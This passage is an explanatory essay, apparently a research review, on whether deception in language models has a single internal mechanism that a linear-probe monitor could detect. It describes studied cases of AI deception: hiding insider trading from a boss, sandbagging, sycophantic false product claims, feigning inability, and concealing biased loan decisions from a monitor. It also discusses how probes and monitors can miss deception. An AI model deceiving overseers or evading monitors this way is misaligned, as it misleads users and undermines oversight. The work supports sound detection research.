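# Should we expect deception or honesty to have a single mechanism inside AI models?

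## How a monitor reads a model, and what it assumes about deception

A deception monitor uses the numbers an AI model computes as it writes to estimate whether the model is deceiving someone. Researchers look at these internal numbers because a model might deceive its users while producing text that looks harmless. Most of this research concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false. Deceiving means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, with or without a lie, and being honest means asserting only what one believes. Many plans for monitoring depend on finding one signal that is present whenever a model deceives. Whether to expect such a signal is an open question, and the evidence comes from brain research and philosophy as well as experiments on language models.

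### What there is to read inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update, partly from the lists for earlier tokens, and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the model uses its final version to predict the next token. The numbers a model computes while processing text are called its activations. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, the residual stream holds 8,192 numbers per token and passes through 80 layers.

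Three numbers fix a point in a room, and 8,192 numbers fix a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space. If the activations for French text tend to lie further along some line than those for English text, the position along the line can serve as a score for French. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds such a line from labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, gives the usual formula. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

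score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights that sets the direction, and b is a constant.

Suppose a model had only three numbers per token, and a probe for deception had the weights (0.5, −1, 2) and the constant −1. One response has the activation (2, −0.5, 1). The dot product multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products, giving 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5, and adding the constant gives a score of 2.5. Another response, with the activation (1, 1, 0.5), scores −0.5. The function 1/(1 + e^−s) turns a score s into a probability, so the probe puts the chance of deception at 92% for the first response and 38% for the second. A third response, with the activation (4, 0.5, 1), also scores 2.5, although its activation is some distance from the first. A linear probe measures only position along its own line, so two responses that a model arrived at in quite different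 ways can get the same score.

To find the weights, researchers collect activations whose labels they know and fit the probe by logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to minimize the total penalty on the probe's predictions. In the version used in *Telling FIBS*, a score of 2.5 receives a penalty of 0.08 if the response was a falsehood and 2.58 if it was not. The language model stays frozen while the probe is trained.

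Two measures of success come up often. One is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three deceptive responses score 2.5, 1.0 and −0.2, and four honest ones score 0.3, −0.5, −1.2 and −2.0. The deceptive response scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest responses above deceptive ones. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, preferred AUROC to accuracy because AUROC measures only ranking, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm.

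A working monitor needs a threshold, which determines its false positive rate, the share of honest responses it wrongly flags. With a threshold of 0, the toy detector catches two of the three deceptive responses and flags one of the four honest ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Real monitors need a far lower rate because deception is presumably rare. If a thousand out of a million responses are deceptive, a false positive rate of 1% still produces almost ten thousand false alarms.

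A probe's score doesn't show how the model produced the response. To find out, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections inside the model that together carry out a task. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) mention circuits that others had traced for several abilities, such as identifying who receives something in a sentence. They doubted that circuits could ever explain a whole network, and proposed studying representations directly, meaning the patterns of activation that stand for a concept such as honesty.

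They also cautioned that accurately predicting behaviour from a representation shows only a correlation. To show that a pattern has a causal role, a researcher must stimulate or suppress it and watch the behaviour change. Removing the pattern tests whether the behaviour needs it, and restoring it afterwards tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. A mechanism is the organised set of parts and steps that causes a behaviour, so a signal that only accompanies the behaviour, as a fever accompanies an infection, is not a mechanism.

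### A probe for deception

The best-known deception monitor of this type comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a project of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. The team deliberately kept the training data simple. They used an idea from Zou and colleagues, which was to give a model the same material under opposite instructions, one honest and one dishonest. Zou and colleagues had subtracted one set of activations from the other and taken the line along which the differences varied most. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead used logistic regression to separate the two sets.

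Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, later rebuilt the probe on a smaller model and described the method in detail. They instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. They then insert the same ready-made factual statement as the model's reply under both instructions, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the". For each token of the reply, they record the residual stream at a chosen layer, and they fit the probe to predict which instruction the model received. They discard the last five tokens because those would reveal whether the statement is true or false, and the probe could then learn to recognise false statements instead of dishonest intent.

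Each pair of instructions yields a single direction, with "told to be dishonest" towards one end and "told to be honest" towards the other. The labels record what the model was told, not whether it lied, and the model wrote none of the training statements. This method assumes that whatever a dishonest instruction changes inside the model also changes when the model deceives for its own reasons. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes under varied conditions, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They concluded that these probes pick up intent rather than subject matter. The result also means that the direction found for deception depends on which form of dishonesty the instructions ask for.

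The probe scores a new response by rating each token and averaging the ratings. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings very different from the blue whale example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the insider-trading scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), which reuses the datasets, distinguishes the model's first report to the boss from a later exchange, in which a model that has already hidden the tip must confirm that it used no inside information. Another test covered sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by instructing the model to do badly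 on some tasks and behave normally on the rest. Short roleplay scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie served both as a test and as a second set of training data, used for an alternative probe.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger an alarm, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. They still judged this insufficient for a robust defence. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After this was corrected, the catch rate at 1% false positives was 73.2%. The discrepancy doesn't affect AUROC, which involves no threshold, so the probe still ranked these responses well, but it was much less useful as an alarm than first reported.

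*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, reports that the probe sometimes fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. Sometimes the scores for individual tokens looked sensible but their mean was misleading. In at least one case, the probe fired on a plainly honest response and nobody could explain why. It also fired far less on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, which the team took as a hint that it might partly detect text about deception rather than deceptive text. The threshold behind the 1% figure came from ordinary chat, so the figure gives little idea of how often the probe would fire on an honest answer to a suspicious boss.

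The comparisons with other detectors were mixed. The probe trained on roleplay separated honest from deceptive responses well but did not separate deceptive responses from ordinary chat. For another version, the team added a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and read the activations after that. This version separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly. The team also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, although the team had spent more effort on refining the probes. Much of the deception in these tests was therefore visible in the text, so success on them is weak evidence that a probe can find deception that a reader would miss. Apollo Research proposed testing probes on that harder kind of deception next.

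### The argument for a single detector

It is not obvious why a probe trained on statements about whales should flag a lie about a stock trade. Something has to carry over from one case to the other. Smith and colleagues put the condition generally: a detector can generalise beyond its training cases only if some consistent mechanism, at some level, is at work whenever a model lies or deceives. They leave it as an empirical matter whether one exists. An engineer can of course build a probe without any theory and see how it does. But nobody can test it on every future deception, least of all on those of models more capable than today's, and trust in the untested cases needs a reason. Spelled out, the reason would go something like this:

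1. Deception is one kind of behaviour.
2. One kind of behaviour has one internal cause.
3. That cause leaves one readable signal in the model's activations.
4. A detector trained on some cases of deception will therefore catch the rest.

Premise 1 depends partly on how we define lying and deception. Smith and colleagues' examples of deception include an opossum playing dead and a poker player's bluff, and they doubt that reflexes and plans have much in common internally. They also ask whether a model acting as a trading bot is deceiving anyone, or only following what it takes to be an instruction to play a role. The premise relates to a long dispute in brain research over whether an everyday word such as "fear" refers to one kind of thing in the brain.

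Even if deception is one kind of behaviour, it might have several causes, which premise 2 rules out. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moves in which one piece moves out of the way to open a line of attack for another. An opponent can spot the pattern and exploit it, yet the program may contain nothing that corresponds to "discovered attack", because each such move can result from a general search for good moves. Philosophers discuss this issue as multiple realizability, the thesis that different underlying structures can produce the same psychological kind. Researchers test the premise in humans by looking for the brain basis of each emotion and by scanning the brains of people who lie. In language models, the most direct evidence comes from grammar, where researchers can trace the circuits for related tasks and see how far they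 overlap.

Premise 3 is about signals rather than causes. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) uses the term "simple correspondence" for the hoped-for relation, in which one variable inside the network matches one state that we attribute to the model as a whole, such as intending to deceive. The paper describes this as an unstated assumption of much interpretability work. The assumption does seem to hold in some cases, since some models have a direction that reliably triggers refusal to answer a request. But a classifier may succeed without having found any common cause, so studies of whether models represent truth in one way or several are relevant to this premise, as are attempts to recognise emotions from patterns of brain activity. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines whether the signal a probe reads during instructed deception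 also drives the behaviour.

The conclusion (4) is the easiest to test directly, by training a detector on some kinds of lie and trying it on others. Published results are mixed. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that transferred between model families and from English to four other languages, while Hopkins and colleagues found that their detectors did far worse on kinds of lie that were not in the training data.

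Such tests alone do not settle the premises. A detector could work even if deception has many causes, as long as those causes share a side effect. Interrogators similarly rely on the extra stress that people often feel when they lie, although people can lie without it. A detector could also fail even if deception has a single cause, if it learned to detect some other feature that happened to accompany deception in its training examples.

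A probe with two labels scores answers on a single line, with honesty at the low end and deception at the high end. Models may have an internal state that accompanies sincere assertion, but it is equally possible that honest answers have nothing in common except the absence of whatever a dishonest instruction triggers. Either would produce a low score, so the score can't distinguish between them.

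## What "a single mechanism" can mean

The claim that deception has a single mechanism could mean any of the following:

1. One direction in a model's activations is enough to read off all its deceptions.
2. One internal variable causes them all.
3. One circuit computes them all.
4. They all fill one functional role, although different parts of the model may fill it in different cases.

A functional role is a job defined by its inputs and outputs. A thermostat's job is to turn on the heating when a room gets cold, and a bent metal strip can do that as well as a microchip can. For deception, the inputs might be what the model believes and what it wants a listener to believe, and the output might be words that will persuade the listener. A variable is a quantity that the model computes at one point and uses later, such as a yes-or-no decision to mislead.

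We can infer very little about directions, variables or circuits from a common role. Suppose a model misleads a customer about a product by working out the true answer and reversing it, and misleads an examiner about its own ability by imitating the mistakes of a weaker model. Both behaviors fill the role, but they could use different components, represent no quantity in common, and shift the activations in unrelated directions. Smith and colleagues give an extreme example, a giant table that stores a language model's answers to a huge number of questions. The table would deceive people just as the model did, but no classifier trained on some of the stored lies could pick out the others, because the way the entries are stored presumably follows no relevant pattern. Nobody could build a complete table, since storing every answer of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would take far more bits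 than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A common cause doesn't require a common circuit either, since several circuits in a model might each trigger the same decision to mislead. Even if there were a common circuit, its activity alone might not reveal deception. The circuit that selects between saying what the model believes and saying something else might run every time the model answers a question, so a monitor would need to know which option the circuit selected. A common signal might also be only a by-product. Smith and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to whether a statement is true or false, regardless of whether the model produced it. This feature would be a useful input to a lie detector even if it played no part in producing lies.

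The common element could also lie outside the activations, in the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues observed in 2025 that when models deceived strategically, they reliably wrote out their intent in their step-by-step reasoning and struggled to take complex actions without doing so. A monitor could therefore look for deception by reading that text. The researchers expected simpler, more reflexive forms of deception to have different mechanisms in different cases.

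### Signals that a model does not use

A probe's success shows only a correlation, as Zou and colleagues cautioned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists several reasons why a successful probe may not have found anything the model uses. The probe may have learned something that tends to accompany the property, just as a word's frequency gives some clue to its part of speech. Later layers may ignore the information that the probe reads. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise.

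*Decodability is Not Causality* tests this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, when it is instructed to judge factual statements falsely. The study breaks the model's activations into 16,384 simpler features using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation with only a few active features. It ranks the features once by how strongly they align with the direction of a published truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True or False answer is to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance alone would give fewer than one.

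Removing features that appeared on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap narrowed to about 10.5% against 6% when the researchers repeated the test on resampled data. Still, the features that only the probe relied on affected the probe's reading much more than the model's answers.

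Even the features that did influence the answers did not control honesty. Removing them changed 86 of 800 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and it did not make the model more accurate. These features apparently make the model more likely to answer "True", so they affect what it says without necessarily causing it to deceive.

The way researchers fit probes may contribute to the problem. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ordinary probes with Distributed Alignment Search, which chooses a direction by the effect of intervening on it. Probes fitted by plain least squares, with no penalty on large weights, could decode their target but failed under intervention. One possible reason is sampling noise, which makes even directions the network never uses correlate slightly with the target. It can't be the only reason, because in a toy model the probes failed even with exhaustive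 data.

Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. It uses activation patching, copying activations from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. Patching the middle-layer activations for the objects changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily, but patching had no effect. A shared cause of deception might therefore exist where a probe finds almost nothing.

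### Describing an agent and describing an algorithm

Angelou and Smith, in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, trace the difficulty to a gap between intentional and algorithmic descriptions of a system. An intentional description treats the system as an agent with intentional states, such as beliefs and desires. An algorithmic description explains, step by step, how the system carries out a task. Strategic deception is an intentional concept because it depends on what the deceiver believes about the world and about other minds, whereas circuits and features are part of an algorithmic description. Better knowledge of a model's algorithms would not by itself show which intentional states they amount to.

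It would be most convenient if each intentional state corresponded to a single variable inside the system. Angelou and Smith think a system is unlikely to use only this arrangement, and they describe three others.

In one, an intentional state consists of simpler states, which may divide further until the pieces have simple correspondences of their own. They suspect that strategic deception is like this. Its likely ingredients include models of the world, oneself and the user, the pursuit of long-term goals, and the ability to hide one's reasoning. They suggest studying these ingredients separately. This is also more practical, because researchers can train a classifier on an ingredient that appears often, while waiting for enough real cases of scheming would be dangerous.

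A network might also be redundant, representing the same fact in three slightly different ways and using one or another depending on how someone phrases the question. A monitor that read only one of the three would miss some cases, although each might be a good signal when the network used it.

Deception would be hardest to monitor if no part of the network corresponded to it. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, stable shapes called gliders travel across the cells, although gliders are not part of the rules. Angelou and Smith also borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organised. If deception is like this, looking for the part that deceives would be a category mistake. A model's deceptions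 could then share a functional role without sharing any variable or circuit.

One objection in the comments on the essay was that it set too high a standard, because interpretability tools can already detect some cases in which a model believes one thing and says another. The commenter added that even if deception involved the entire network, narrowing it down to half of the network would be progress. Smith replied that they didn't really disagree. Some intentional states may well have simple correspondences inside the model, but researchers shouldn't assume that every state they care about has one. Angelou added that even if all the relevant states did, the tools for finding these correspondences might not arrive before models that can carry out a deceptive plan.

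The same commenter then proposed a way around the problem. Some evidence suggests that believing a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, corresponds to something simple inside the model. If so, a detector could catch all intentional lying by comparing what the model believes with what it says. On the commenter's view, strategic deception is a kind of intentional lying, so a model that never triggered the detector would not be strategically deceptive. This is probably the best argument that a monitor could work even if deception has no single mechanism, because the monitor would only need a reliable way to read beliefs.

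Smith liked the general approach but doubted the premise about beliefs. What is true of a belief about a fixed fact, such as one about Paris, may not be true of the belief that a safeguard is adequate or that a program has no security flaws. The detector would also have to identify which belief was relevant to each statement and find it in the network. And a speaker can mislead without lying, by saying whatever the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true. The commenter accepted this last point, but suggested that models might represent whether their claims are true even when this has little influence on what they say. This is possible and can be tested, but a deceiver who says only true things would still pass a belief check.

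Smith and colleagues later suggested a version of the proposal that partly deals with this, in which testers ask a model follow-up questions after a test and check whether it believes its answers. A model that had misled someone with true statements would then have to admit it or lie. They still saw difficulties, because training can make a model produce a false statement as a fixed response that has little connection to its beliefs.

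Another commenter thought that partial solutions would be very useful in practice, and that Angelou and Smith were too confident that even much more interpretability research would not yield a reliable detector. The reply conceded that they might have been overconfident, and that training a probe on labelled examples might not require solving the correspondence problem, although someone still has to decide which examples count as lies, and lying involves belief.

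### How simple is refusal?

Angelou and Smith gave the refusal direction as their example of a simple correspondence. It seemed to let researchers replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement along a single direction, but later findings are more complicated.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. In all the models it tested, it found cones of up to five dimensions, where a cone is the set of all positive combinations of a few perpendicular directions. So in these models, at least five perpendicular directions could each control refusal, which researchers had attributed to a single direction.

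In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and similar behaviour, including declining dangerous requests, saying that a question is incomplete, and explaining that the model has no body. For each kind, they averaged the activations for prompts that called for it and subtracted the average for harmless prompts. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals based on missing information or inability.

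Despite these differences, pushing the activations along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more often whether or not the request was harmful. The refusals differed mainly in style, with some directions producing moral judgements and others terse expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a small core of features common to the different kinds, along with many that appeared in only one or a few.

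We would see a cosine of 0.5 if each direction combined one common component with an equally large component of its own. Pushing along any of them would then increase the common component, which would explain why they all made the models refuse. But the cosines are only weak evidence for this, and the overlap in features is better evidence. Ten of the 11 directions came from subtracting the same pool of harmless prompts, so anything unusual about that pool would make all ten look more alike.

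Refusal therefore gives some support for a common cause, but little for a single direction. Refusal is also more likely than deception to have a single mechanism, because developers deliberately train chat models to refuse and refusals sound alike, whereas nobody trains the typical model to deceive in a uniform way.

### Recognising deception and deceiving

Joad and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and Sun that splits refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal. Deception needs a similar distinction. A model represents deception when it summarises a spy novel or notices that a user is trying to trick it, but it isn't deceiving anyone in either case. A signal that was present whenever the model represented deception would be a single signal, but it wouldn't show whether the model itself was being deceptive.

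Research on emotion has a related problem. Many studies report that language models have internal representations of emotions, but their test passages usually name the emotion, so a probe might only be detecting words like "furious". For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that convey emotions through circumstances alone. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn opposite. In six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes separated these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.999 or 1. When probes had to tell eight emotions apart, AUROC was 1 to 7 percentage points lower on passages without emotion words than on passages with them. Keeman concluded that detecting emotional content and identifying the emotion are separate processes.

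The evidence from patching is less clear. Keeman copied activations from a passage about one emotion into the model's reading of a scene about another, and all 17 attempts counted as successes. Keeman took this to mean that the activations carried a general signal of emotional importance, which helped the model read the scene correctly. But the paper defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the copied passage, so the result would suggest that the activations carried that particular emotion.

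All of this concerns what models detect in text they read. Detecting grief in a scene doesn't mean a model is grieving, and Keeman doesn't claim it does. Similarly, a probe's response to stories about liars isn't yet evidence of what happens when the model lies. Smith and colleagues warn that the choice of training data can hide the difference between reading about lying and lying. If researchers label a response as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning contains a stated intent to deceive, every deceptive example contains words about deception, and a probe can succeed by detecting those words.

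To check that the probe wasn't detecting vivid writing, Keeman gave it 24 detailed but unemotional stories, and it classified none of them as emotional. An equivalent test for deception would use honest text about deception, such as a confession or a plot summary, and lies that don't mention deceiving. A probe for the act of deceiving should respond only to the lies. Apollo Research's probe sometimes responded when the model confessed to an earlier deception, so it would not fully pass the honest-text half of this test.

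### Two kinds of lie, two numbers each

A toy model shows how transfer from one kind of lie to another can mislead researchers about a common signal, and how a pooled probe, trained on several kinds together, can mislead them too. Suppose a model has only two numbers per response. Honest answers scatter around the point (0, 0), with random noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Lies scatter in the same way around some other point, which depends on the setting. With enough data, a probe trained in one setting will point from the average honest answer to the average lie. Its AUROC in any setting is

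AUROC = Φ(gap / √2)

where the gap is the distance from the average honest answer to the average lie, measured along the probe's direction, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two noisy scores, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2.

In Case 1, lies differ from honest answers by (1, 2) in setting A and by (1, −2) in setting B. The horizontal coordinate might be an intention to mislead, which rises by 1 in both settings. The vertical coordinate might be the length of the answer, if lies are longer than honest answers in A and shorter in B. A probe trained on A points along (1, 2), so it mostly measures length. Along this direction, the gap between lies and honest answers in A is √5, or 2.24, which gives an AUROC of Φ(1.58) = 0.94. In B, the gap is (1 × 1 + 2 × −2) / √5 = −1.34 and the AUROC is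 0.17, so the probe usually ranks lies below honest answers. A probe along the horizontal axis alone has an AUROC of 0.76 in both settings.

In Case 2, lies differ from honest answers by (2, 0) in setting A and by (0, 2) in setting B. Perhaps the horizontal coordinate makes the model agree with mistaken users, and the vertical one makes it deny its abilities. A probe trained on A scores 0.92 on A and 0.5 on B. But a probe along (2, 2), the sum of the two differences, separates lies from honest answers by 1.41 in each setting and scores 0.84 on both.

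| Probe | Case 1, setting A | Case 1, setting B | Case 2, setting A | Case 2, setting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Trained on B | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Trained on both | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The pooled probe does worse in Case 1, where the two kinds of lie have something in common, than in Case 2, where they don't. So neither a probe's failure to transfer nor a pooled probe's success shows whether the two kinds of lie share a signal. The same ambiguity applies to Ying and colleagues' pooled probes for truth and to classifiers of emotion trained on brain scans.

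Case 2 contains one direction that reveals both kinds of lie, so in that limited sense deception has a single signal. But such a direction exists even when the kinds of lie are unrelated, because the sum of any number of differences at right angles to one another points partly towards each. With four unrelated kinds of lie, each 2 units from honest answers, the pooled probe scores 0.76, the same as the shared axis in Case 1. With ten kinds, each 6 units away, it scores 0.91. A model with 8,192 numbers per token has room for many unrelated kinds of lie.

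A more informative test is to run the pooled probe on a kind of lie that was not in its training data. If the new kind differed from honest answers only along a third axis, the pooled probe from Case 2 would score 0.5 on it. If the new kind also raised the horizontal coordinate by 1, the pooled probe from Case 1 would still score 0.76. That score would show only that the signal is common to these kinds of lie, and the model might not use it.

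Changing the activations can show which coordinates cause lying. Suppose the horizontal coordinate causes the lies in both settings in Case 1, while in Case 2 it causes only those in setting A and the vertical coordinate causes those in setting B. Resetting the horizontal coordinate to its honest average, while leaving the vertical one alone, would stop the lies in both settings in Case 1 but only those in setting A in Case 2. Resetting only the vertical coordinate would change the length of the answers in Case 1 without stopping any lies, and in Case 2 it would stop only the lies in setting B. If resetting the shared horizontal coordinate in Case 1 had no effect on lying, that coordinate would be a by-product rather than a cause.

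Steering along the pooled direction, which means adding some of it to the activations, would not distinguish the cases. It would raise the horizontal coordinate in Case 1 and both coordinates in Case 2, so in either case honest answers would turn into lies in both settings. Removing the pooled direction has a similar problem. In Case 2 it would move the average lie in setting A from (2, 0) to (1, −1), halving the coordinate that drives it, and would weaken the lies in setting B by the same amount. Joad and colleagues infer a common core of refusal partly because a direction averaged over all 11 kinds of refusal affected every kind. A mixture of unrelated directions could do the same, so this result is weaker evidence for a common core than it looks.

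Adding the direction from setting A to honest answers in setting B would be more informative. In Case 1, adding (1, 2) raises the horizontal coordinate by 1, as much as in a typical lie, so the model should start lying in B even though the probe from A ranks B's lies and honest answers in the wrong order. In Case 2, adding (2, 0) leaves the vertical coordinate unchanged, so B's kind of lie should not appear. Removing A's direction from B's lies would be misleading, however, because in Case 1 it would move the average lie in B from (1, −2) to (1.6, −0.8), increasing the coordinate that drives the lying.

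A better approach is to choose the direction by its effects from the start, as Distributed Alignment Search does. Applied to setting A alone in Case 1, it should pick the horizontal axis, since changing the length of an answer doesn't change whether it is a lie. Researchers could then test that axis in B. If it controlled lying there too, they would have good evidence of a common cause. To learn whether one circuit was responsible, they would still have to trace which components set the coordinate in each setting and check whether disabling the ones found in A also stopped the lies in B.

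## What counts as deception and what counts as honesty

In the toy model, we assumed we knew which answers were lies. In a real experiment, researchers have to decide which answers count as lies, and that depends on how they define lying. Philosophers have long disagreed about the definition, and some of their distinctions affect what a probe could find.

### Lying, misleading and not caring

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from the most widely accepted definition, that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be there. By this definition, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true. Someone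 who sincerely passes on a falsehood is mistaken, not lying.

Many philosophers drop the requirement that a liar wants to be believed, and define lying as asserting what one believes to be false. A witness who is afraid of the defendant may give false testimony that he expects nobody to accept, and most of us would still say that he lied. This broader definition also suits research on AI models, because it is easier to find out what a model believes than what it wants a listener to believe. Jokes, irony and lines in a play don't count as lies under this definition because the speaker isn't asserting them.

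Deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a false belief, and it doesn't require words. Kant's example is packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Deception also has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception. A monitor reads the model's activations before the listener has reacted, so it can detect at most an attempt to deceive.

A true statement can deceive too, and philosophers call a statement that does this a palter. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of a Mr Bronston, who was asked under oath whether he had ever had accounts in Swiss banks. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had personal accounts, and his answer suggested that he had not.

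Omission is harder to classify. If I hide part of a newspaper to keep you from learning about an earthquake, you are ignorant but not mistaken. If I let a child go on believing in Santa Claus, the child has a false belief that I could have corrected. Some philosophers count both as deception, and others count neither. If deception means causing a false belief, silence counts when the speaker uses it to create or preserve one.

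Bronston's answer was honest if being honest means asserting only what one believes. In everyday use, "honest" also implies not trying to mislead, so calling the answer honest sounds wrong. But the narrow sense is useful here because it separates whether a statement matches the speaker's beliefs from whether the speaker is trying to mislead someone. A signal for one of these might carry no information about the other.

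Some speakers don't care whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *On Bullshit* that this indifference is the essence of bullshit, which need not be false. Unlike bullshitting, lying requires a belief about the matter, because liars have to keep track of what they take to be the truth in order to lead others away from it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this into a measurement. For each statement they record p, the probability of its being true that the model gives when answering a multiple-choice question, and y, which is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite. Their index is

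BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 0.99. If it claims the reverse, r is −0.99. Both give an index near 0, and the sign separates honesty from lying. If it claims that only the first and last are true, r is 0 and the index is 1. The measure breaks down for a model that says yes to everything, because a correlation is undefined when y never varies, yet such a model is about as indifferent to truth as one could be.

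Liang and colleagues applied these ideas to a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8B, before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying users immediately. When its information showed that a product lacked a feature the user wanted, the assistant claimed the feature was present 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When its information didn't cover the feature, the figures were 20.9% and 84.5%. Contradicting the information looks like lying, and making a claim without any looks like bullshit. The training increased both, but that doesn't mean the model produces them in the same way.

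### What the words ask of a model

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that deceiving, in the traditional sense, requires intentions, and that lying requires beliefs and the ability to make assertions. Whether any AI model has these is controversial. If we weakened the definitions and called a model deceptive whenever it persistently misleads its users, there would be little reason to look inside it for deception, since the word would describe only the model's effect on people.

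The alternative is to look for states that function as beliefs and intentions. Williams and colleagues describe a proposal on which internal states can be more or less like beliefs. A state that only carries information about whether a statement is true is not much like a belief, but it becomes more like one if the model also uses it to guide its behaviour. This is the same distinction as that between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Smith and colleagues are more permissive, and attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. On their view, a model could have a belief without any single internal state that represents it.

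### Five hard cases

**A model playing a character.** An actor who says false things on stage isn't lying, because nobody is meant to believe them. Smith and colleagues discuss a test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, that casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents. After a breach, the President asks whether one has occurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured him that all was well and described its rigid posture and steady voice. It was apparently writing fiction for whoever wrote the prompt. But role-play doesn't excuse false statements when the listener doesn't know about it. A model that plays a bank employee on the phone to a real customer is deceiving the customer, even if it is only following its instructions.

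When a model gives the right answer, the user objects, and the model switches to the user's answer, the same text could be an honest error, a lie or bullshit. It is an honest error if the objection changed the model's belief, and a lie if the belief stayed the same. It is bullshit if the model was only producing whatever would please the user, which is how Liang and colleagues classify sycophancy.

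Models sometimes say they can't do things they plainly do in other contexts. Smith and colleagues suggest that this may come from training models to refuse, and leave open whether the models are aware of the ability. A model that is unaware of it is making an error, but a model that knows it can write a piece of code and says it can't, to avoid the work or to look harmless in a test, is lying.

An explanation that omits the real cause of a decision is deceptive only if the model has some grasp of what it is leaving out. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which approved or rejected them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Its summaries concealed the real reason for the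 decisions, but it may have learned only to use harsher wording, with no plan to hide anything.

**A model told to lie may still say something true.** It may have ignored the instruction, chosen a truth that misleads, or, like Sartre's prisoner, believed the statement was false. Researchers who label responses by the instruction would call all of these deceptive, and can mislabel many responses as a result. When Berger told Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to deceive by lying in answer to 97 questions, it chose the honest answer 42 times and the lie only 30 times.

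### Deceiving without a false statement

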